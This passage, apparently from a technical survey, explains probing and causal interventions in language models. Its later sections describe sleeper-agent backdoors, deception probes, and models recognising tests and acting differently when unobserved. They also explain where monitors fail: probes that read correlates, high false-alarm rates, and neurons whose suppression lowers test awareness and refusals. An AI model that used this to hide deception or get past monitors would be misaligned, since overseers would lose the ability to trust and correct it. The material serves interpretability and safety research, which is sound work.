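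Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, found the same thing in a more realistic setting. They used natural language inference problems that replace one noun phrase with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. If someone has a dog, they have an animal, but if someone has no dog, it doesn't follow that they have no animal. The correct answer depends on two properties, the relation between the two phrases and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of inference. The researchers erased these properties from the vector that enters the classifier at the end of the model. For one version of RoBERTa, the results were:

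| Erased property | Probe accuracy before (%) | Change in probe accuracy | Change in accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6 | −40.4 | +0.1 |
| Direction of inference | 87.7 | −46.2 | −0.1 |
| Both together | 64.5 | −44.0 | +0.3 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.1 | −37.5 | −1.6 |

The information must have survived the erasure, because this model's classifier has no other input. Yet by the usual logic of amnesic probing, we would conclude that the model uses neither the two properties that determine the answer nor the answer itself. In a second version of RoBERTa, erasing the answer did lower accuracy by 16.5 points.

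Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the erasure removed too few directions from a large and redundant representation. RoBERTa's standard classifier may also have used information that a linear probe misses, because it has a hidden layer. The random control was uninformative because removing a few random directions never affected accuracy.

They also tried the opposite intervention, keeping only the directions the probes found. Accuracy on the task rose quickly as they added directions for the correct answer, for the two properties combined, or for the relation between the phrases. Those for the direction of inference did not do clearly better than random ones. Results with random directions varied so much that as few as three could sometimes match the full representation, so a single random draw would be a poor control.

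### Exact linear erasure

Iterative nullspace projection stops when a new probe fails, but a probe may fail because it had too little data or was poorly optimised. *LEACE* replaces this trial and error with a theorem. For cross-entropy and any other loss that is convex in the probe's output, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average representation. Making the class averages equal is therefore enough to hide the property from linear probes.

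There are many ways to do this, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least on average. For a property with two labels, it amounts to

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta^\top (r - \mu)}{\theta^\top \delta}\,\delta, \qquad \theta = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all representations, $\delta$ is the difference between the two class averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations. LEACE measures the property along $\theta$, much as a probe would, but makes the correction along $\delta$.

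In the earlier example, a noun's representation is $(y + 3n,\, n)$, where $y$ is the noun's grammatical number and $n$ is an unrelated quantity. The best probe has the direction $(1, -3)$, but singular and plural nouns differ on average only in the first entry.

| Erasure | Altered vector | Can a linear probe still read $y$? |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the probe's direction | $(0.9y + 3n,\; 0.3y + n)$ | Yes, and perfectly if $n$ stays between −0.3 and 0.3 |
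| Project out the difference between the averages | $(0,\; n)$ | No |
| LEACE | $(3n,\; n)$ | No |

Projecting out the probe's direction makes the averages equal only if that direction is parallel to $\delta$. Otherwise the averages still differ, which explains how a new probe can recover the property so easily. Projecting out $\delta$ erases the property, but a later layer that takes $n$ from the first entry would lose $n$ too. LEACE avoids this because it removes only $y$.

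*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that with two labels, LEACE removes at most one direction. It also notes that a linear score can still carry information about how to rank examples when the two classes have equal averages. Suppose that along some direction, three out of four plural nouns lie at 1 and the fourth at −3, while three out of four singular nouns lie at −1 and the fourth at 3. Both averages are zero, so no linear probe can reduce the cross-entropy, yet the rule "plural if above zero" is right 75% of the time.

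The averages also have to be equal in the right set of examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes equality over the whole dataset from equality within each group of task labels. Averages can be equal over the whole dataset but differ within groups. In BERT's early layers, for example, the directions for number in nouns and in verbs are roughly opposite, so if a researcher pools nouns and verbs, the difference between singular and plural may largely cancel out. LEACE would then change little, and number would remain readable among the nouns and among the verbs.

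LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, which is its most serious limit. In the XOR example, a property is 1 at two opposite corners of a square, so both classes have their average at the centre. LEACE therefore leaves these vectors unchanged, and the two neurons in the next layer can still compute the property. *LEACE* infers that a model cannot use a property once no classifier in some family can beat a constant guess, provided that the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes clearly do not meet this condition at layer 6 of BERT. *LEACE* conjectures that erasing a property from all nonlinear probes without destroying other information is computationally intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

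### Damage to other information

An erasure can also remove too much. Any projection along a direction that mixes two properties affects both. In the earlier example of the result that Kumar and colleagues proved, the probe weights a property and its companion equally. Projecting out its direction changes the usual vectors and the exceptions as follows:

$$(y,\, y) \to (0,\, 0), \qquad (3y,\, -y) \to (2y,\, -2y)$$

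Suppose a model uses only the second entry, which represents the companion property. After the erasure, its predictions on most examples are no better than chance, so its accuracy drops even though it never used the property the researcher meant to erase.

To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which a property never varied and then erased that property. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as *nobody* and *never*, which are common in contradictions. Enough rounds of iterative nullspace projection reduced this classifier to random guessing when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, but not when they were uncorrelated. On two datasets of tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell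 below 60%.

Training a classifier on data where a property has a single value, as in the past-tense data of Ravichander and colleagues, does not guarantee that the classifier ignores the property. For one artificial task, however, the researchers could measure reliance directly. The classifier detected number words such as *fifteen*, and the property was sentence length. In one test, they stopped the erasure as soon as accuracy began to drop. Changing a sentence's length then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure, so the erasure had made the classifier depend on the property.

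In an amnesic test, these drops would count as evidence of use. Removing random directions would not reveal the mistake, because they are unlikely to affect the companion property. Elazar and colleagues' other control, restoring the true label, should work better, since a classifier that never used a property gains little from getting it back. But if the property predicts the answer, the restored label helps even a classifier that never used it. Kumar and colleagues recommend first trying an erasure on a classifier known not to use the property. They also found that the correlation in the probe's training data causes much of the damage, and researchers can often balance that data.

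Two erasure methods can make the class averages equal and still give very different estimates of how much a model relies on a property. *LEACE* compared its method with an older one, SAL, which doesn't account for correlations between entries of the representation. Erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B with SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits per byte, about two and a half times as much as with LEACE. Both results would have passed the random control. Most of SAL's extra loss presumably comes from damage to other information.

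### Measuring completeness and intervention selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure in BERT on subject-verb agreement. Completeness is how fully an intervention removes or changes the target property, here the grammatical number of the subject. Intervention selectivity is how well it leaves another property unchanged, here the number of an attractor just before the verb. They measured both with validation probes trained on separate data in which the two properties were independent.

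For a reversal, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. For a removal, the probe should be left with no preference, so with two values completeness is

$$C = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $p$ is the probability the probe gives to "singular". If the probe still gives "singular" 90% after a removal, completeness is only 0.2. Intervention selectivity, $S$, is 1 if the probabilities for the other property stay the same and 0 if they change as much as possible. The harmonic mean of the two, $2CS/(C+S)$, is the intervention's reliability. These are the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

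| Method | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear reversal | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear reversal | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

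Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to move a blank into or out of a relative clause. The nonlinear methods adjust the vector step by step until a small neural network predicts the opposite value. They were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Removal did worse than reversal in nearly every layer. More reliable interventions also tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb.

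AlterRep and iterative nullspace projection use the same probes, so the gap between them comes from what they do with the probes' directions. Reversing the number of *boy* should give roughly the representation of *boys*, but Canby and colleagues suggest that removing it has no real counterpart, because every subject in an English sentence has a number. A validation probe trained only on vectors from real sentences may therefore respond unpredictably to one with number erased.

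Like the validation probe, BERT's later layers learned from real sentences and are not retrained after the intervention. The comparison is therefore fair to removal, even though a newly trained probe might have found no trace of the property. A new probe tests whether information about the property is still available, while a validation probe tests whether a model component trained on normal vectors would register the change. A causal test needs to pass both checks. Completeness doesn't detect overshooting, so a reversal that goes much too far still counts as complete. The measure of intervention selectivity covers only properties the researcher has thought to probe, which in this experiment was one.

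### Reversing a property

A reversal also allows a more specific prediction than an erasure. If BERT chooses between *is* and *are* at random after an erasure, its representations may just be damaged. Damage alone is very unlikely to make it choose the wrong verb as consistently as it did after Hao and Linzen's reversal at layer 8. They found similar results in 25 copies of BERT trained from different random initial weights.

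They also checked for side effects by applying the same intervention to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted these words as well as before, whereas reversing eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words, by an average of 52.8. The number directions therefore seem to carry little information that matters for these words. This is weaker evidence about nouns and verbs, because the intervention moves a vector in proportion to its position along the number directions. Words without grammatical number probably lie close to zero there, so the intervention may hardly have changed them.

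The strength of the intervention is another reason for caution. Setting $\alpha = 5$ moves a vector to the opposite side, four times as far out as it started, and BERT may never produce such vectors. An interchange intervention, like the one in Hanna and colleagues' study, avoids this problem by inserting a vector that the model computed for a real sentence.

Hao and Linzen acknowledge that although a successful reversal shows that BERT uses a linear encoding, a failed one cannot prove that it does not, because BERT might use an encoding that iterative nullspace projection cannot detect. For example, their reversals at layer 12 failed until they took the directions from the masked verb instead of the subject.

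### Effects that the model would not normally produce

Even an intervention that changes the output exactly as predicted can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output using three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

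The output depends on $x$ only through the third unit. The first unit also contains $x$, but nothing downstream uses it. The second unit would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so it is called dormant.

Now suppose we intervene along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the third unit. We run the network on 1 and replace the part of its activations along $v$ with the corresponding part from a run on 5. The activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The difference between the two runs along $v$ comes from the first unit, which has no effect on the output. The intervention transfers part of this difference to the second unit, which does affect the output but is never active in a normal run. The result is therefore misleading evidence that the network stores its input along $v$.

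This problem is less likely when the reversal uses an ordinary probe. The second unit is always zero, so a probe trained from zero weights leaves that unit's weight at zero. It weights the first and third units equally, and reversing the activations along its direction gives $(-x, 0, -x)$, the vector the network would produce for $-x$. The risk is greater when researchers train a direction for its effect on the output, because that training rewards dormant directions. Rescaling all units to the same variance before training a probe also increases the risk, because it gives more weight to units that barely vary.

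Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in GPT-2 Small, using the task in which the model has to continue *John gave a drink to* with *Mary*. They trained directions to carry the order of the two names, then measured how much replacing the activations along those directions reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong name.

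| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer in block 8 | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part of this direction that can affect the output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream after block 8 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

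Replacing the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing a single direction within it weakened it considerably. The layer has 3,072 neurons and its output has 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the output. The trained direction got most of its effect from these dimensions, much as $v$ did from the first unit. The direction in the residual stream, however, kept its effect in the researchers' further tests.

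In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally cause variation in dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a good explanation may involve such dimensions. In the toy network, they apply the test from the third row of the table to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Keeping only the part of that direction that can affect the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right answer.

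That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Rescaling it to length 1, as is usual for such interventions, makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction $v$ also gives 5, so this form of the test cannot separate the two in the toy network either. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes $v$ the direction that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

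Wu and colleagues also consider the result in GPT-2 too weak to need explaining. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and the direction in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2% of its answers, so they regard the search as having failed. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. This is a fair defence of their measure, but it also means that the clearest case in a real model is a partial effect.

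Comparing an intervention with replacement of the whole vector at the same site is more informative than the label. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this comparison to test whether a trained intervention has an effect that the network itself does not produce. The feed-forward direction fails the test because replacing the whole layer has the opposite effect. Even the accepted direction, in the residual stream, has a larger effect than replacing everything there (140.7% compared with 123.6%). Keeping the change small does not prevent this problem, because a trained direction can activate a dormant pathway with a change no larger than the natural difference between two inputs.

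Replacing the whole vector could hide a real encoding if two encodings in it normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility but find it implausible as a general explanation, because they expect such directions in nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that exchange a property.

### Maps that can fit any explanation

Some researchers go further and test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, change a variable, translate the result back into activations, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's. The map is usually linear, but the evidence for nonlinear encodings might seem to justify allowing any map.

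Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs, which would make the test uninformative. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations, and that each possible output can be produced by some activations. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that make the network give that answer. The map performs the algorithm, while the network only has to preserve its input and respond to changes in its activations.

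Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with Pythia models that had random weights and could not do the task with the two names. A nonlinear map still achieved 100% agreement with the algorithm. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect agreement, so the complexity of the map does contain information about the model. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

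Causal tests have the same problem as mutual information, where an unrestricted probe finds almost every property in almost every network. Researchers who use interventions therefore still have to choose a family of functions. A linear map avoids this problem but will miss encodings like the onion representation. An untrained network is a useful control, because if the same kind of map also succeeds there, its success is not evidence of what training has taught the model.

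### Inferences from interventions

The table assumes that the researcher has measured the model's performance before and after the intervention and has compared it with random directions.

| Outcome | Permitted inference | Remaining alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A new probe recovers after the intervention, whatever happens to performance | The property is still present, so the test does not show whether the model needs it | The model may read the removed copy, the remaining copy or neither |
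| New probes fail and performance does not drop, at a site that the information can bypass | The model can do without whatever the erasure removed at this site | Other words or later layers supply the property, or it survives in a nonlinear form |
| New probes fail and performance does not drop, although the task requires the property and the erasure covers every path | The erasure was incomplete | None that involves the model ignoring the property |
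| Performance drops about as much as with random directions | None about the property | The intervention damaged the network in general |
| Performance drops much more than with random directions | The model needs something that the erasure removed | The erasure also removed a correlated property, or the later layers cannot process the altered vectors |
| A reversal produces the predicted wrong answers and leaves other predictions intact | The model's output depends on this encoding | The intervention went too far or activated a dormant pathway |
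| A reversal has no effect | This change at this site does not control the output | The model uses another direction, a nonlinear encoding or a copy elsewhere |
| Replacing a trained direction works, but replacing the whole vector does not | The direction can control the output | A dormant pathway, or two encodings that normally cancel out |
| A flexible map succeeds on the trained network and on an untrained one | None about what the model has learned | The map itself carries out the algorithm |

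## Which claims require reliance: representing, explaining and monitoring

Not every use of a probe calls for an intervention. Suppose a linear probe separates deceptive from honest answers in a language model with 95% accuracy on new examples. People might cite this result in support of any of four claims:

1. The activations contain information about deception.
2. The model represents its answer as deceptive.
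3. The model relies on that encoding when it produces the answer.
4. A monitor built from the probe can detect deceptive answers in practice.

The result supports the first claim for answers like those in the test set, but the third needs a causal test. It is less clear what evidence the other two need. Philosophers disagree about what representing a property requires beyond carrying information about it. A monitor can work even if the third claim is false, but it then depends on a correlation that may not last.

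### Harding's three criteria

Machine-learning researchers call any vector that a network computes a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for internal states that stand in for something and so help to explain what a system does. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns this stronger sense into a set of tests for neural networks.

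One of Harding's examples is a version of BERT that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects *John danced waltzes across the room*. A researcher might suggest that BERT took *waltzes* for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT can represent a word's part of speech and can get it wrong. Harding therefore proposes three criteria for saying that the activations at some site represent a property:

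- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The test for information is the familiar sanity check, a probe whose loss on new examples is below some threshold.

The test for use is an intervention that reduces the information available to the later layers. Since nobody knows how those layers decode it, Harding uses probes as stand-ins. The researcher trains many successful probes of the kinds that the later layers could plausibly implement, and the intervention has to make all of them less certain. If $g$ is one of these probes, $h$ the activation and $a(h)$ the altered activation, the condition is

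$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probe's prediction. Probes for other properties must meanwhile give nearly the same predictions as before. If both conditions hold and the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information.

A mild intervention can meet the first condition. If a probe's confidence in "singular" falls from 99% to 90%, its entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.47 bits, which is enough even though the probe still answers "singular". Harding sees this as an advantage, because a small change is less likely to disturb other properties. Iterative nullspace projection goes much further and makes a linear probe as uncertain as possible. But after a mild intervention, the output may not change even if the model relies on the property, so a null result is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

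To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves the activation so that the stand-in probes' predictions come closer to the true label. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented the property. In Harding's example, the researcher changes the activation until the probes' predictions for *waltzes* move closer to "noun", then checks whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues came close to this test when they made BERT's agreement errors less likely by shifting the blank's activation further towards "outside the relative clause".

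An interchange intervention tests for misrepresentation less directly, because it inserts an activation from another sentence, which corrects the error only if the model represented that sentence correctly.

No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property, so Harding accepts that experiments can only approximate the tests. Whether a model represents something therefore becomes a matter of degree. Harding also offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

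### Information that a system can exploit

*Representation in large language models* proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind this behaviour.

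The paper illustrates exploitability with a map of Toronto. If its owner could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it would still carry information about the streets, but the owner could not exploit that information. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the owner does depends on that information.

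A model may be unable to exploit information that a probe can decode if the probe is more powerful than the model's later layers. The paper therefore recommends small, simple probes, since a deep network should be able to compute anything that a linear probe can. It concludes that if a carefully chosen probe can decode the information, the model can exploit it.

### A readable property that nothing later reads

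A probe can extract information from BERT's last layer that the model doesn't use for its prediction. In *The boy that holds the keys \_\_\_\_ to the movies*, a linear probe can read whether *boy* is singular or plural from that word's layer-12 vector, but BERT predicts the verb from the masked position's layer-12 vector alone.

This vector meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion, at least for agreement. It also cannot misrepresent number in Harding's sense, because correcting it would never improve the choice of verb. By these tests, the vector does not represent number for this task.

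The step from decodable to exploitable fails here even though the probe is as simple as possible. A simple probe's success shows that a later component could decode the information if it received the vector and had suitable weights. It doesn't show that the model has such a component. The paper's definition of exploitability gives the right answer, since it requires that the system's behaviour can depend on the state, and the paper expects researchers to establish this partly through interventions. Only the shortcut through probing fails. (Fine-tuning could connect a new classifier to this vector, so whether BERT "can" exploit the information depends on whether one allows for further training.)

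On Harding's account, whether a vector represents number also depends on the task. BERT may use the same vector to reproduce the word *boy* rather than *boys*, and the vector could then represent number for that task but not for choosing a verb. *Representation in large language models* rejects this view on the grounds that a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map helps to explain any journey through the city. That requirement is reasonable for a general theory of representation, but Harding's narrower claim is more useful for explaining how BERT chooses verbs, because an encoding used only to reproduce nouns does not explain agreement.

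The paper also objects to the misrepresentation criterion. A map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who never leaves them, and a perfectly accurate map misleads someone who holds it the wrong way round. A representation's accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure. Harding's test partly answers this objection because it depends on how the system uses the state. Correcting the side streets would not help the driver who stays on the highways, so by that test the map does not misrepresent anything for that driver's task.

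### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists train classifiers on brain scans in much the same way, and can often tell from the activity in a region what kind of object a person is looking at. As with probing, this doesn't show that the region represents the object, since its activity could carry the information without the rest of the brain using it. Harding's project follows earlier attempts to apply philosophical accounts of representation to methods in neuroscience.

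Neuroscientists can intervene too, for example by stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses. *Representation in large language models* notes that they also disagree about how to interpret the results, because causes in the brain overlap and back one another up. Networks are easier to study this way because researchers can run the same input as often as they like and change something different each time. They also have a complete description of BERT's connections, which nobody has for a human brain, so they can rule out any effect of *boy* at layer 12 on the verb without doing an experiment.

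The visual system also shows that a correlated property is not always misleading. According to the paper, neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain processes their activity as information about objects. A probe for objects in that area would detect activity that is correlated with objects, and the brain uses that activity to recognise them.

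### Explaining and detecting

In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability in a way that excludes probing alone, because probing generally gives no usable understanding of how the model works. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses that causal methods can then test.

A "sleeper agent" is a model that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a statement that the year is 2024. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for one by asking whether the model was doing something dangerous and taking the difference between the model's average activations for "yes" and "no". Their examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the resulting direction still identified triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99.

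The researchers' explanation was that triggered and ordinary inputs lie so far apart in the model's activations that many directions separate them. So the detector's success gives little reason to think the model uses this particular direction when it misbehaves. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter doesn't need to use a direction that the model itself uses, because the filter's purpose is to flag danger, not explain it.

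A barometer works in the same way. Its needle falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm, but the forecast is still useful. It stops being useful when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, because the needle falls with altitude in any weather.

A deception probe may be in the same position. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers a model with a feature that is always active when it deceives. This is the easiest case for a detector, whether the feature helps cause the deception or is a by-product of it. A harder case, also from the paper, is a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers. Its deceptive answers might have nothing in common internally for a probe to find.

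Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to detect deception in answers from models of different sizes. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, between 70 and 80% for models with more than 7 billion, and above 90% for versions trained to reason before answering. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers and close to chance in the early ones.

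They also used iterative nullspace projection to count the linear directions that encode deception. They found 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models. The count can include correlates that the model ignores, so the larger models need not have 100 ways of deceiving. A monitor can use all of these directions, but explaining the deception requires finding out which of them the model uses.

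Even 90% accuracy can be inadequate for a monitor if deception is rare. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and that a probe correctly classifies 90% of deceptive answers and 90% of honest ones. Out of a million answers, it flags 900 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 99,900 of the 999,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged answers is deceptive. A probe that detected the true cause of deception with the same accuracy would have the same problem, so the problem does not depend on whether the model relies on what the probe detects.

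### When the correlate and the behaviour come apart

A probe that detects only a correlate of a property may fail without warning when the correlation ends. *Representation in large language models* describes a test by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true from false statements in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The probes were 72 to 97% accurate on ordinary statements but much less accurate on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases below chance. They had probably learned something that correlates with truth only in sentences without a negation.

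*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a similar problem in probes meant to catch deception. Researchers often train truth probes on contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so in every training example the true answer is also the one the task prescribes. Researchers can't tell from this data which of the two the probe has learned to read, and the difference appears only when the model's task is to deceive.

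If the answers are yes or no, the prescribed answer in a deceptive context is always the opposite of the true one. Scoring a probe against the prescribed answers instead of the true ones swaps the two groups that the AUC compares, so

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

A probe with an AUC of 0.2 for truth therefore has an AUC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer. This could happen because the model has learned to hide what it knows, or because the probe detected the prescribed answer from the start. Training examples where the true and prescribed answers differ would help distinguish these explanations.

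A monitor has an advantage if it reads an encoding the model relies on, because an encoding the model needs to produce a behaviour must be present whenever that behaviour occurs, however unfamiliar the input. An encoding that is only a side product might be absent. The advantage disappears if the model can produce the behaviour in several ways, because the monitor might track only one of them.

### Reading and changing test awareness

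Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but this misses recognition that the model doesn't put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

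A probe could fill this gap if it detected recognition that does not appear in the text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such probes for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and took the average difference in activations between the two. At the best layer, this direction separated real conversations from test questions with an AUC above 0.7 in every model.

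The probe's score barely correlated with whether a model mentioned being tested. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and mostly no better than for a random direction. However, the comparison was not very sensitive, because all the prompts came from a single honesty test and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness, which left little variation to predict.

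Heidari and colleagues also added the direction to the activations of four of the models, which raised those models' scores for mentioning tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction can therefore influence what the models write. However, the strongest additions were as large as a typical activation, and some settings made one model return empty answers.

To get a label for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. Telling the model whether it is being tested strongly affects how often the symbol appears. On a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, it appeared in less than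 1% of answers on every dataset.

They then tried to predict the symbol with probes built on the original model, before this training. The table compares the direction that steered best with the probe that predicted best, just before the model began its reasoning:

| Prompts | AUC, steering direction | AUC, best probe | Answers with § (%) | Steered towards "test" (%) | Steered towards "real use" (%) |
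|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| Test awareness (EvalAwareBench) | 0.494 | 0.512 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 0.2 |
| Test awareness (Triggers) | 0.443 | 0.527 | 4.8 | 45.7 | 0.0 |

On three of the four datasets, the steering direction predicted the symbol no better than chance, yet pushing the activations along it greatly changed how often the symbol appeared. A direction with a strong causal effect can therefore be useless for monitoring. The direction's high score on the reasoning questions is misleading, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol there with an AUC of 0.973.

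The model produced the symbol itself, and sampling the same prompt again made little difference to how often the symbol appeared, so the activations for the whole prompt largely determined the outcome. The information must therefore have been in the model, but the probes failed to extract it. Two other kinds of detector did not reliably predict the symbol either.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect on safety behaviour. In earlier studies, steering had changed both how often models mentioned tests and how they responded to harmful requests. This suggested that models refuse such requests partly because they recognise a test, but a steering direction might also act on refusal directly.

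The researchers looked for neurons in QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity in the other sentences. Across QwQ-32B and three versions of a second model, this lowered the rate of mentioning tests from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. Fixing random neurons had little effect.

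They also applied a linear probe to the model's internal state, and it separated descriptions of testing from descriptions of real use with an AUC of 0.814. The intervention lowered the probe's score even when the text stayed the same, so the intervention did more than stop the model from writing about tests. The evidence is weaker for prompts where the model had not yet started reasoning. On these, holding 30,000 of the selected neurons fixed lowered the score by 1.98, but holding the same number of random neurons fixed lowered it by 1.07.

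QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the intervention, including in runs where it had not mentioned a test. The missing mentions explained only 4 to 10% of the decrease. To measure the direct effect on refusal, the researchers repeated the intervention without changing activations along a known refusal direction. The model still hardly mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals came back, so about half of the original effect came from changing refusal directly. If the two estimates can be added, about 40% of the decrease remains unexplained, which could reflect weaker recognition of tests or some other effect of the intervention.

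If the researchers had only measured refusals before and after the intervention, they could easily have attributed the whole decrease to test awareness. They avoided this by controlling for another property that the same neurons affect, much as Harding's account of use requires.

### When prediction is enough

Reliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for monitoring. The sleeper-agent detector worked without any evidence that the model used the detector's direction, while Donnelly and colleagues' steering direction had a clear effect on the model but usually failed to predict its behaviour. A monitor must predict the behaviour reliably on the inputs it will receive, with a false-alarm rate low enough for how often the behaviour occurs.

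Those inputs are difficult to predict. Someone who suspects that a probe reads a correlate can test it on examples where the correlate and the behaviour do not occur together, as Levinstein and Herrmann did with negated statements. A causal test can also help, because evidence that the behaviour depends on the encoding is a reason to expect the probe to keep working on unfamiliar inputs. A developer who plans to prevent the behaviour by removing the encoding needs the causal test, since removing a by-product would leave the behaviour in place and might disable the monitor.

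Barez and colleagues recommend probes for early detection but warn against judging a model's safety or alignment from probing results. These positions are compatible because a flag from a well-tested monitor is a reason to look at an answer more closely, while the absence of flags is only a null result from one probe family at a few sites. The model might still be deceiving in a way this probe cannot detect.
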